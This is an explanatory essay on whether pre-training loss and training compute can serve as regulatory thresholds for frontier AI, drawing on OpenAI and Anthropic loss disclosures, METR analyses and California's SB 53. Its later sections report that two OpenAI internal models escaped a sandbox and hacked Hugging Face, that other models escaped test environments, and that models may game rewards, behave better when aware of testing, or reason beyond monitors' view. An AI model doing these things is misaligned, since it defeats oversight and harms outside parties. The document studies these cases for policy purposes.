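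Leading developers rarely publish loss curves or run logs. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released only the pre-training loss of successive models, which outsiders could try to interpret the way a regulator would.

### OpenAI's losses

On November 22, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI base models (pre-trained models before any post-training), going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of the training data. It had already used this kind of text to track GPT-4.5's training. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that public benchmarks had become unreliable because models trained on much of the internet had often seen the questions. Private code avoids that problem, but outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

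GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 and an unreleased internal model 0.732, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, while the internal model gives it 48%.

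The internal model's figure is the most useful for judging what OpenAI had not released. It is 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's. That gap is more than twice the one between GPT-4 and o3, which came out two years apart.

Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He argues that loss sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do. It may also give warning of abilities nobody has tested for. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier stage.

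He also links particular losses to abilities. An existing model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. That forecast depends on the earlier pattern continuing.

### Why loss fell faster in 2026

Two days after OpenAI's post, Cotra and Denain published METR's analysis. They plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left the internal model out of the fit. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of between four and ten times.

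OpenAI would get from the internal model's 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new rate, compared with almost a year and a half at the old one. Whether the new rate will last depends on its cause.

AI may have begun to speed up pre-training research, in which case the rate could hold or increase. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a similar burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

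gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, and then fixed the problem. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also had far more chips by then than its last successful large run had used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. If gw is right, the rate should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare compute.

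Anthropic's data, published on December 4, gives gw some support. METR added to its analysis that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. That pattern fits a stall and recovery at one company, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from AI at both.

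Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artefact. OpenAI tested its models on code, and recent models are trained with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their general ability rises. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape but considers it possible. He also notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. A small sample adds random error, but every model was tested on the same text, so chance alone is unlikely to produce a steady fall of more than 0.1.

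Ivanov tested the objection about code on 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For each base model, he calculated loss on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all written after the models' training data ended. The link between loss and the Epoch index hardly depended on the mixture he used. This weakens the objection but doesn't settle it, because these were not OpenAI's models and OpenAI may have changed its data mixture more sharply.

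Neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a break in early 2026, which is also puzzling. METR researchers proposed an explanation on December 5, in a note that had less review than METR's full reports. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. OpenAI's models improved mostly in this way in some years and through lower loss in others, so the indices could rise steadily throughout.

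The history fits this fairly well. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar losses, so OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's index scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. An official would have needed the index to notice OpenAI's 2024 speed-up and the loss to notice the change in early 2026.

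METR said that more data would help to interpret the curve. OpenAI could resolve much of the dispute by publishing each model's training compute and its loss on several kinds of text. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve should coincide with much larger runs. Raschka expects some future gains to come from choices such as how much code to put in the training mix, the kind of change that worries Ord.

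### Why two companies' losses are not comparable

Suppose two companies test their models on the same file of 1,000 bytes. Company A's tokeniser splits it into 250 tokens, and company B's splits it into 200 longer ones.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 250 | 200 |
| Average loss per token | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Total loss on the file | 250 | 240 |
| Bits per byte | 0.361 | 0.346 |

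Company A reports the lower loss, but company B's model predicts the file better. Each of B's tokens covers more text and is harder to guess, but the file contains fewer of them. The last row divides the total loss by the file's 1,000 bytes, so the tokeniser no longer matters, and by $\ln 2$, which converts it to bits. Magic used bits per byte to compare its models with open ones on private code.

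The same problem can arise within one company. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for it. If, hypothetically, the new tokeniser split OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.859 in GPT-4's units. Most of the apparent standstill between the two models would then be an artefact of the tokeniser change, and METR's sevenfold speed-up would shrink to about fourfold. OpenAI could easily publish the real percentage.

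A common tokeniser would not be enough to make the losses comparable, because the test text matters at least as much. Anthropic's strongest released model, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237, less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's. But each company tested on its own code, and one codebase may be much more repetitive than the other, so the gap doesn't show that Fable predicts text three times as well. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two curves.

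Even the slopes of loss curves should be compared with some caution. A drop of 0.01 is a larger share of Anthropic's loss than of OpenAI's, and nobody knows how much of either loss is irreducible. Converting the drops to percentages doesn't solve this, because the irreducible part could differ between the two codebases.

Trends within one company are more reliable if the text and tokeniser stay the same. Whatever makes OpenAI's code easy or hard to predict affects all its models, so most of that effect cancels when an official compares one model with the next. A change in the training mixture still affects the comparison, so Ord's objection applies even to a single company's curve.

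A regulator could make losses comparable by collecting new test text of several kinds, keeping it secret until the models had finished pre-training, and asking each developer to report bits per byte on each kind. Ivanov did much the same with open models. The developers would still have to run the test, or let an inspector run it, because nobody outside has their base models.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

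Kaplan answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's losses since Claude 1, together with scores on AECI, the company's in-house version of the Epoch index. Several models had nearly equal loss but very different scores. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI models in their public one, so comparisons are safest between models from the same company.

| Model | Pre-training loss, on the company's own code | AECI score |
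|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, while the score rose by 22 points, mostly because of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the higher-scoring o3.

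Loss works much better for comparing models from the same period. 机器之心 also gives the figures for Anthropic's 2026 models, including three that the company had not released. A straight line fitted to the loss and score of four released models (Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2) adds about 6.5 points for each 0.01 drop in loss. Applied to the unreleased models, the line gives these predictions:

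| Unreleased model | Loss | Score predicted from loss | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 0.238 | 179.6 | 175.8 |
| September 2026 | 0.231 | 184.2 | 181.8 |
| November 2026 | 0.225 | 188.1 | 186.3 |

All the predictions are too high, but by less than 4 points. An official with only the released models' scores and a list of losses would have known that Anthropic had a model well ahead of Fable 5.2, which scored 179.4. According to Kaplan, the November model is the strongest Anthropic uses internally.

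The line is fitted to only four models, and it fails on older ones. It predicts 153 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is over 12 points too high, and its prediction for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is almost 23 points too high. Anthropic has greatly improved its post-training since then, so a model with the same loss now scores much higher. An official would have to refit the line every few months, and even a newly fitted line could fail if the company changed its post-training for one model.

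Ivanov measured how quickly the relationship between loss and index score changes among open models. A formula using only loss and release date explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best open reasoning models improved. Ivanov isn't sure that this rate applies to closed models. If it does, a loss figure goes out of date more slowly than a FLOP figure, because loss already reflects the gains from better pre-training.

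### The dispute over common limits

Kaplan agrees with Pachocki that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) without human oversight. He also calls loss an excellent research tool. But he thinks using it to set limits has three drawbacks, the first being that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning.

Pachocki partly anticipates this by combining loss with other measures. His supporters could add that GPT-4.5's low loss reflected its potential. With as much reinforcement learning as o3, it might well have beaten o3, because reasoning training works better on a stronger base model. A limit on loss would therefore restrict what a developer could later build from a base model, even if that model was unimpressive on its own.

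Kaplan also objects that a company could easily make its loss look worse. It could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of training, train partly on a different objective, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. The finished model need not be any less capable, and customers don't pay for low pre-training loss. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, which auditors could more easily detect. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, however capable it is otherwise.

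This objection applies most strongly to a legal limit. It matters less for a figure a company uses to plan its own research, because the company wants that figure to be accurate. A regulator could therefore ask for the loss records engineers relied on during the run, rather than a number prepared for the filing. But once companies expect the request, they may change what they record.

Kaplan also argues that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards smaller base models with much more intensive reinforcement learning, and that this could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Companies might move ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage to get around the limit.

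As evidence, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through post-training in the same batch. In automated audits, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, so the models with larger and stronger bases behaved better. He calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be in a test, which may be why it behaved better. The evidence comes from a company that would be subject to the limit.

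OpenAI is more worried about the opposite risk, that a stronger base model can solve more tasks without writing out its reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. OpenAI found that models could do more tasks this way as loss fell, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less readable. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. But he expects monitoring models to improve too, and thinks that capping pre-training while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted would be riskier. Neither company has published an experiment that compares the two risks directly.

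Lorica mentions the further difficulty that companies could use a pause at the limit to find better training methods. A company that did so might cross the limit quickly once allowed to, with a recipe that needed less compute than before.

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning while also tracking a model's general ability after post-training, its ability to evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how involved people remain in that research. He also supports an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company should wait some days before using a new internal model for capabilities research, so that evaluators have time to test it.

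Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to that of their own staff. These evaluators could examine the full run log, including the checkpoint tests and practice tasks that neither company has published. How much a regulator would learn depends on what the evaluators are allowed to share, and Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could share in its October assessment.

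## A worked estimate from a single report

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it has trained a model with $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and will keep it in-house. A year earlier, the same developer released a model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP, which outsiders have tested thoroughly and which scores 160 on the Epoch index. Both models are invented, but the rates of progress below come from the studies described in earlier sections.

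The new run used half as much compute as the old one. At the Llama rate of about 9 index points for every tenfold increase in compute, an official looking only at operation counts would expect the new model to score almost 3 points lower.

### The range from compute alone

If pre-training has become three times as efficient in the meantime, the new model has $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ times the reference model's effective compute. Better post-training might be worth a further factor of between 1 and 10, which makes the range 1.5 to 15. In index points, that is

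$$9 \times \log_{10} 1.5 \approx 1.6 \qquad \text{to} \qquad 9 \times \log_{10} 15 \approx 10.6$$

so the new model would score between about 162 and 171. The sixfold yearly rate, which already includes at least some post-training, gives $0.5 \times 6 = 3$ times the reference, or about 164.

The factor of 1 to 10 is a judgement. Ivanov's open models gained 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, which is equivalent to about a sixfold increase in compute, so the factor probably covers an ordinary year. It would not have covered the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI scores GPT-4o at 128 and o3 at 147, and at the Llama rate that gain is equivalent to more than a hundredfold increase in compute.

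The other inputs are uncertain too. The yearly gain in efficiency could be anywhere from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, and the reported compute could be 30% off. On a logarithmic scale these errors are about 0.23 and 0.11 either way, compared with 0.50 for post-training. If they are independent, they combine to

$$\sqrt{0.23^2 + 0.50^2 + 0.11^2} \approx 0.56$$

The middle estimate is 4.7 times the reference, so the range becomes 1.3 to 17 times, or about 161 to 171 on the index. Post-training accounts for almost 80% of the variance. Even if auditors established the operation count exactly, the range would still be about 1.3 to 17 times.

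Ten points make a large difference on a single test. Suppose a hacking benchmark has a difficulty of 168 on the index scale and a slope of 0.2 per point. A model at 161 would score 20% and a model at 171 would score 65%. The calculation assumes that hacking ability follows the general index, which is generous.

### What each extra item is worth

Suppose the developer also reports the new model's pre-training loss, measured on the same text as the reference model's, and the two losses are equal. The new base model is about as good as the old one, so any improvement has to come from post-training, which could add between 0 and 9 points. The range moves down slightly, to 160–169, and is only a point narrower. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan writes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. In this example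 the lower bound is the reference model's score.

Loss is much more useful when the reference models are only a few months old, as they were for Anthropic's three unreleased models.

Alternatively, the developer could report how it split the compute. Suppose reinforcement learning took $2 \times 10^{25}$ of the new model's $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and $10^{25}$ of the reference model's $10^{26}$. Pre-training then used $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which at threefold efficiency is equivalent to $9 \times 10^{25}$, the same as for the reference model. Reinforcement learning compute has doubled, but there is no general rule for converting that into points, so the official needs the developer's records from the reference model. If those show 3 points for each doubling, the new model gains 3 points from the extra compute. Better reinforcement learning methods might make the same compute up to four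 times as effective, which would add as many as 6 more points. The range is then 162–170. Without the older records, the official would learn only that most of the gain probably comes from reinforcement learning.

The developer could also report test scores for checkpoints. Suppose the model scored 161 a quarter of the way through reinforcement learning and 164 halfway through. If each doubling of the steps keeps adding 3 points, it would finish at about 167. Progress could slow, or jump as it did when DeepSeek allowed longer answers, so a margin of 2 points either way seems reasonable.

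There is a little evidence on how close a checkpoint can come to the finished model. METR's chart of Anthropic models includes two unreleased models that share dates with public ones. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) interprets each pair as different checkpoints of the same pre-trained model. The scores in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year.

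| What the developer reports | Estimated index score |
|---|---|
| Total compute | 161–171 |
| Total compute and loss on the same text | 160–169 |
| Total compute and the reinforcement learning share, with the older model's gain per doubling | 162–170 |
| All of the above | 163–169 |
| Scores at two checkpoints | 165–169 |

Checkpoint scores help most, because they come from tests of the model itself. They also reveal less to competitors than a loss figure or the split of compute would, so developers might resist the request less. On the hacking benchmark, the predicted range would narrow from 20–65% to 35–55%, and the official could improve the estimate further by asking for checkpoint results on hacking tasks. However, the developer chooses the tests and the token budget, and a small budget would make the estimate too low.

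### The same method on released models

For some real models, both the compute and the score are public. The predictions below start from an older model's index score and add 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute and 7 points a year for better methods, which is the sixfold rate converted to index points. The compute ratios for the Llama and DeepSeek models come from the companies' published parameter and token counts.

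| Older model | Newer model | Newer model's compute relative to the older one's | Months between them | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-70B | Llama 3.1-405B | 5.8 times | 0 | 132 | 128 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 3.2 times | 11 | 136 | 137 |
| GPT-4o | o3 | About the same | 11 | 135 | 147 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Llama 4 Maverick | One seventeenth | 8 | 122 | 133 |
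| Llama 3.1-405B | DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | One twelfth | 8 | 123 | 137 |

The method did well on the first two pairs, where one company scaled up a similar recipe. Its estimates were 11 to 14 points too low on the other three. The ratio for o3 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, as Kourabi and Patel report, and leaves out the extra reinforcement learning compute. Five pairs are a small sample, and the index scores are uncertain by several points. The test is also easier than a real forecast, because the studies behind the two rates drew on models from the same period as these pairs.

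Published forecasts based on compute have had similar trouble. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* measures task length by how long a person would need, and finds that the tasks a model can complete half the time get about five times longer with each tenfold increase in training compute. The post estimates that a model would need about $10^{35}$ FLOP to do a task that takes a person 100 years. The same trend predicts tasks of less than half an hour at $10^{26}$ FLOP, which is nine factors of ten lower. AISI's strongest models in 2026 managed hacking tasks of about 14 hours, and at 80% reliability, a stricter standard. The tasks are different, and AISI's models may have used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. But Kaplan's disclosure makes it likely that some models near the frontier used no more than that, in which case the prediction was too low by a factor of roughly 30.

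According to the post, its fit can't separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. For example, Qwen2 72B, an open model from Alibaba, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but can do much longer tasks. In the invented report, the new model used half the compute, so the fit would predict that the tasks it can do are about 40% shorter, although it is probably the stronger model.

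*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities (2025)* compares six ways to predict benchmark scores. Two predict the score directly from a model's release date or training compute, and four first predict a general measure of ability. The paper's main forecasts use release date to predict a model's place in a ranking based on people's votes between chatbot answers, and then use that to predict the score. The paper forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems, by the start of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved about 81%. So a reasonably good forecast was possible without any compute figure, at least for the best model. But an official can't tell from a date whether a particular unreleased model is anywhere near the best.

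### Large runs and small runs

The errors on real models were lopsided, which affects what officials can conclude from the size of a run. Suppose officials are worried about any model that scores 165 or more. That score is 5 points above the reference model's and corresponds to about 3.6 times its effective compute.

If the developer reports a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP, ten times the reference, the model will pass 165 unless the developer uses its compute only about a third as well as it did a year earlier and gains nothing from post-training. At \$2 per H100-hour the run would cost about \$1.6 billion, so the developer has presumably checked its methods on smaller runs first, which makes such a failure unlikely.

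If the developer reports $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a twentieth of the reference, the method gives 152 to 162. An official couldn't safely conclude from this that the model is below 165, because a 72-fold gain from other sources would be enough to reach it. Threefold better efficiency and tenfold better post-training together give a 30-fold gain, so things that the estimate ignores, such as a stronger teacher model, would only need to add a factor of 2.4. That outcome is unlikely for a typical model, but the last three rows of the table above show errors of about that size or larger.

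A large run is therefore good evidence that a strong model exists or that somebody tried to build one, while a small run is weak evidence that no strong model exists. Reports on planned runs are especially useful because there is no model to test yet, so a compute figure would be among the best evidence available. Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model by six weeks in late November, according to Faisal. In the discussion that backslashN started, Nesov guesses this run will take about $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, five times his guess for Fable 5.0. He also estimates new methods have roughly tripled effective compute since Fable 5.0. If both guesses are right, the new base model will have about 15 times Fable 5.0's effective compute. At the Llama rate, that is worth 11 index points before any gain from post-training.

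If the reported run was large but failed, the official overestimates the model. If gw is right that OpenAI struggled for about two years to scale up pre-training, reports from that period could have listed large runs that produced little. Even a successful large run can disappoint, as GPT-4.5 did. The mistake is easy to correct, since a single loss figure on a familiar text would reveal the failure. The report would still show that the developer has the chips for a large run and intends to train at that scale, and engineers may be able to repair the run from a saved checkpoint.

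**A small model distilled from a hidden large one.** Llama 4 Maverick comes close to this case, because Meta distilled it from the unreleased Behemoth. Maverick's own training took a seventeenth of the compute of Llama 3.1-405B, yet it scored 5 points higher. Distillation doesn't explain the whole gap, because Maverick also had a mixture-of-experts design and newer data. Nesov suspects that Anthropic may have similarly distilled Opus 4.8 from Mythos 5's base model. He also thinks that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more pre-training, so a developer that counted only the added compute could report a tiny run for a leading model. To catch such cases, officials need to ask which models supplied the starting weights and the training data.

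**A first report from an unknown company.** If the company has released no models, the official has to calibrate on another company's, which can produce large errors. DeepSeek's earlier model, V2, predicted V3's score to within a point, but Meta's Llama 3.1-405B gave a prediction almost 14 points too low. An official who used DeepSeek's efficiency to predict Llama's score would have overestimated it by about as much. If errors of that size are normal, the range for the invented report grows from 161–171 to roughly 151–181. That range is about as wide as the gap between GPT-3.5 and o3, which is too wide to help with any decision about the model.

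Anthropic's speed-up also came much later than OpenAI's, as nostalgebraist noticed, so an official who applied OpenAI's rate of progress to Anthropic would have overestimated its models for about a year. For a new company, the easiest remedy is to ask for results on a few standard benchmarks and use them to predict results on harder tests, as Ruan and colleagues did.

### A few days with the model

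If evaluators could use the unreleased model for a few days, they could run the standard benchmarks and calculate an index score directly. The score would still have a margin of error, as Epoch AI's ranges of 144 to 149 for o3 and 152 to 158 for Gemini 3 Pro show. A few days of testing would therefore measure general ability about as precisely as a good set of checkpoint scores, but the evaluators would no longer have to trust the developer's choice of tests.

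The advantage of direct testing is much larger for a particular skill. Evaluators could put the model in a simulated network, see how many steps of an attack it completes, and then check whether it gets further with a larger token budget. They could not learn either from a compute figure, however exact. But direct tests have limits too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the skills that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure even in public models, which anyone can test.

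Evaluators rely on developers for information as well as access. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used its own test results, the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's statements about the model's expected abilities and training. METR then extrapolated the trend aggressively over six months and judged that further development would pose low risk in the areas it had studied. But it could not rule out a break in the trend, such as from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute. A report on planned training runs would have shown METR whether such an increase in compute was coming.

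## Thresholds as a first filter, and the models they miss

A regulator can use a compute figure to decide which developers to question, even if the figure leaves a model's index score uncertain by ten points. *Training Compute Thresholds* made that case in 2024, and later evidence supports some parts of it much better than others.

### The case for a compute line

Heim and Koessler think that tested ability, estimates of risk and effective compute would all measure danger better than training compute, but that nobody can get these early and cheaply enough to screen a whole industry. Developers can easily calculate training compute before a run starts, and outsiders can check the figure. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold mostly spares small firms.

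Heim and Koessler also consider the threshold hard to evade. A developer that keeps its architecture and training method but cuts compute to stay below the threshold gets a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. They regard gains from better algorithms as gradual progress rather than evasion.

They would let the threshold trigger precautions as well as notification and testing, as long as the developer may drop any precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute.

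Heim and Koessler's advice that regulators count only pre-training compute is now outdated. They gave it partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Reinforcement learning now takes far more, so a count limited to pre-training could miss most of a model's compute. They were right that scaling laws give no basis for adding the two kinds of compute together, but a filter can work without an exact conversion between them. California and the EU both count post-training compute.

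### Hooker's objection

In 2024, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026) and concluded that hard-coded compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler replied that her paper "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them.

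The relationship between training compute and capability is uncertain for individual models. Llama 3.1-405B took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train by the usual formula, well above the European threshold. DeepSeek-V3 took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, a third of the threshold, yet its March 2025 version scored 9 points higher than Llama on the Epoch index. Screening the two by compute would have flagged only the weaker model.

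Mistakes like this do less harm if most dangerous models still come from developers above the line. There is some evidence that they do. The companies that disclosed escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which all have enormous amounts of compute. The sample is biased, though, since a small developer might not notice an escape or might keep quiet about it. The disclosures are also better evidence about companies than about models, because the compute totals of the models involved aren't public.

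Hooker was also right that the relationship between compute and risk was changing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best index score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the speedup beginning in April 2024. Growth in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete sped up by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models. Heim and Koessler had thought the relationship might weaken gradually, but the jump from GPT-4o to o3 took only 11 months. By late 2026 the American threshold was missing some frontier models, as Kaplan's disclosure about Claude confirmed.

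The conclusion that thresholds fail depends heavily on their being hard-coded. The 2023 order told the Commerce Department to update its technical conditions regularly, and the AI Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold. California's threshold is much harder to change. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. According to the California Assembly (2025), the legislature replaced that power with a yearly report containing recommendations.

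A regulator who can change the threshold still has to decide whether to raise or lower it. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 81 models will exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP by the end of 2028, with the number added each year also growing. The growing number of models is a reason to raise the threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler give no rule for weighing the two.

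### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack

A threshold reduces risk only through the duties it triggers. The duties in California's SB 53 got their first serious test in late July 2026. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI disclosed this itself. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

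"Threshold" here most naturally means the seriousness of the incident, not the compute line. The law contains both. Its duties concern frontier models, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines as models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Developers of such models have to report an event only if it is a "critical safety incident". National Law Review describes the kinds of event that qualify:

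- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a model uses deception against its own developer to subvert safety controls.

The California Assembly's summary defines a catastrophic risk as one that would result in more than 50 deaths or \$1 billion in damage. Public accounts of the hack mention no injuries and no damage on that scale. OpenAI lost control of two models in any ordinary sense, but under the law a loss of control counts only if someone is hurt.

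The clause on deception comes closest to applying, because a model that escapes from a sandbox has defeated a safety control. But the clause applies only if the models deceived OpenAI to escape. As enacted, it also requires that the behaviour show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Officials could apply those conditions only with a detailed account of how the models got out.

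So the definition of an incident is enough to explain why the law did not apply, and the compute threshold may have played no part. OpenAI has not published training totals for the two models, and the totals may well have exceeded $10^{26}$ FLOP. If they did, the models were frontier models and the hack still was not reportable. If they did not, both the threshold and the definition of an incident excluded the hack. Lowering the threshold to $10^{25}$ would not have made the hack reportable in either case, unless the deception clause applied.

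Being unreleased did not in itself exclude OpenAI's models from the law. According to the copy of the law on Counsel Stack, an incident report has to state whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model, which would be pointless if internal incidents never counted. It is less clear whether the law covers models still in training, because the definition refers to a model that "was trained" with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and an unfinished run may not have reached that threshold. A developer, however, comes under the law as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold.

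California's own review concentrated on incidents. Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting report, released on November 18, recommends expanding incident reporting and requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The state would also get the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The governor's announcement refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

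The compute threshold falls under the California Department of Technology's separate yearly review of the law's definitions. The law requires the department to consider whether developers can know before training that a definition covers them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler listed all three as advantages of compute, so any replacement would be judged on compute's strengths. The department stopped taking public comments for this review on June 1, before the Hugging Face hack and Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute.

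### Proposals to change the law

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on August 21 it became the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

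That would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack, and the word "could" might also bring in near misses. It would leave out an agent that disables monitoring inside its own company, and one that damages an outside system without touching confidential data. The request therefore fixes the part of the law that failed in July, but its definition is rather narrowly fitted to that incident. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have accepted the original, tougher bill, SB 1047.

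Since June, Anthropic has recommended that rules cover large developers' models trained with at least $10^{25}$ FLOP, the threshold the EU already uses. This would probably bring in many of Anthropic's own models that a $10^{26}$ threshold leaves out.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the proposed $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold on November 30. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that it is about 100 times below the roughly $10^{27}$ FLOP of leading models. He said it could therefore impose rules meant for the most advanced systems on smaller firms and independent developers, while richer companies could absorb the cost.

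Sacks's figure of $10^{27}$ looked weaker as a threshold after Kaplan's disclosure four days later. It may still fit the largest runs, including Anthropic's next one if Nesov's guess is right. But a threshold needs to be below the smallest run that can produce a frontier model, and on Anthropic's evidence, that run is now less than a tenth of Sacks's figure.

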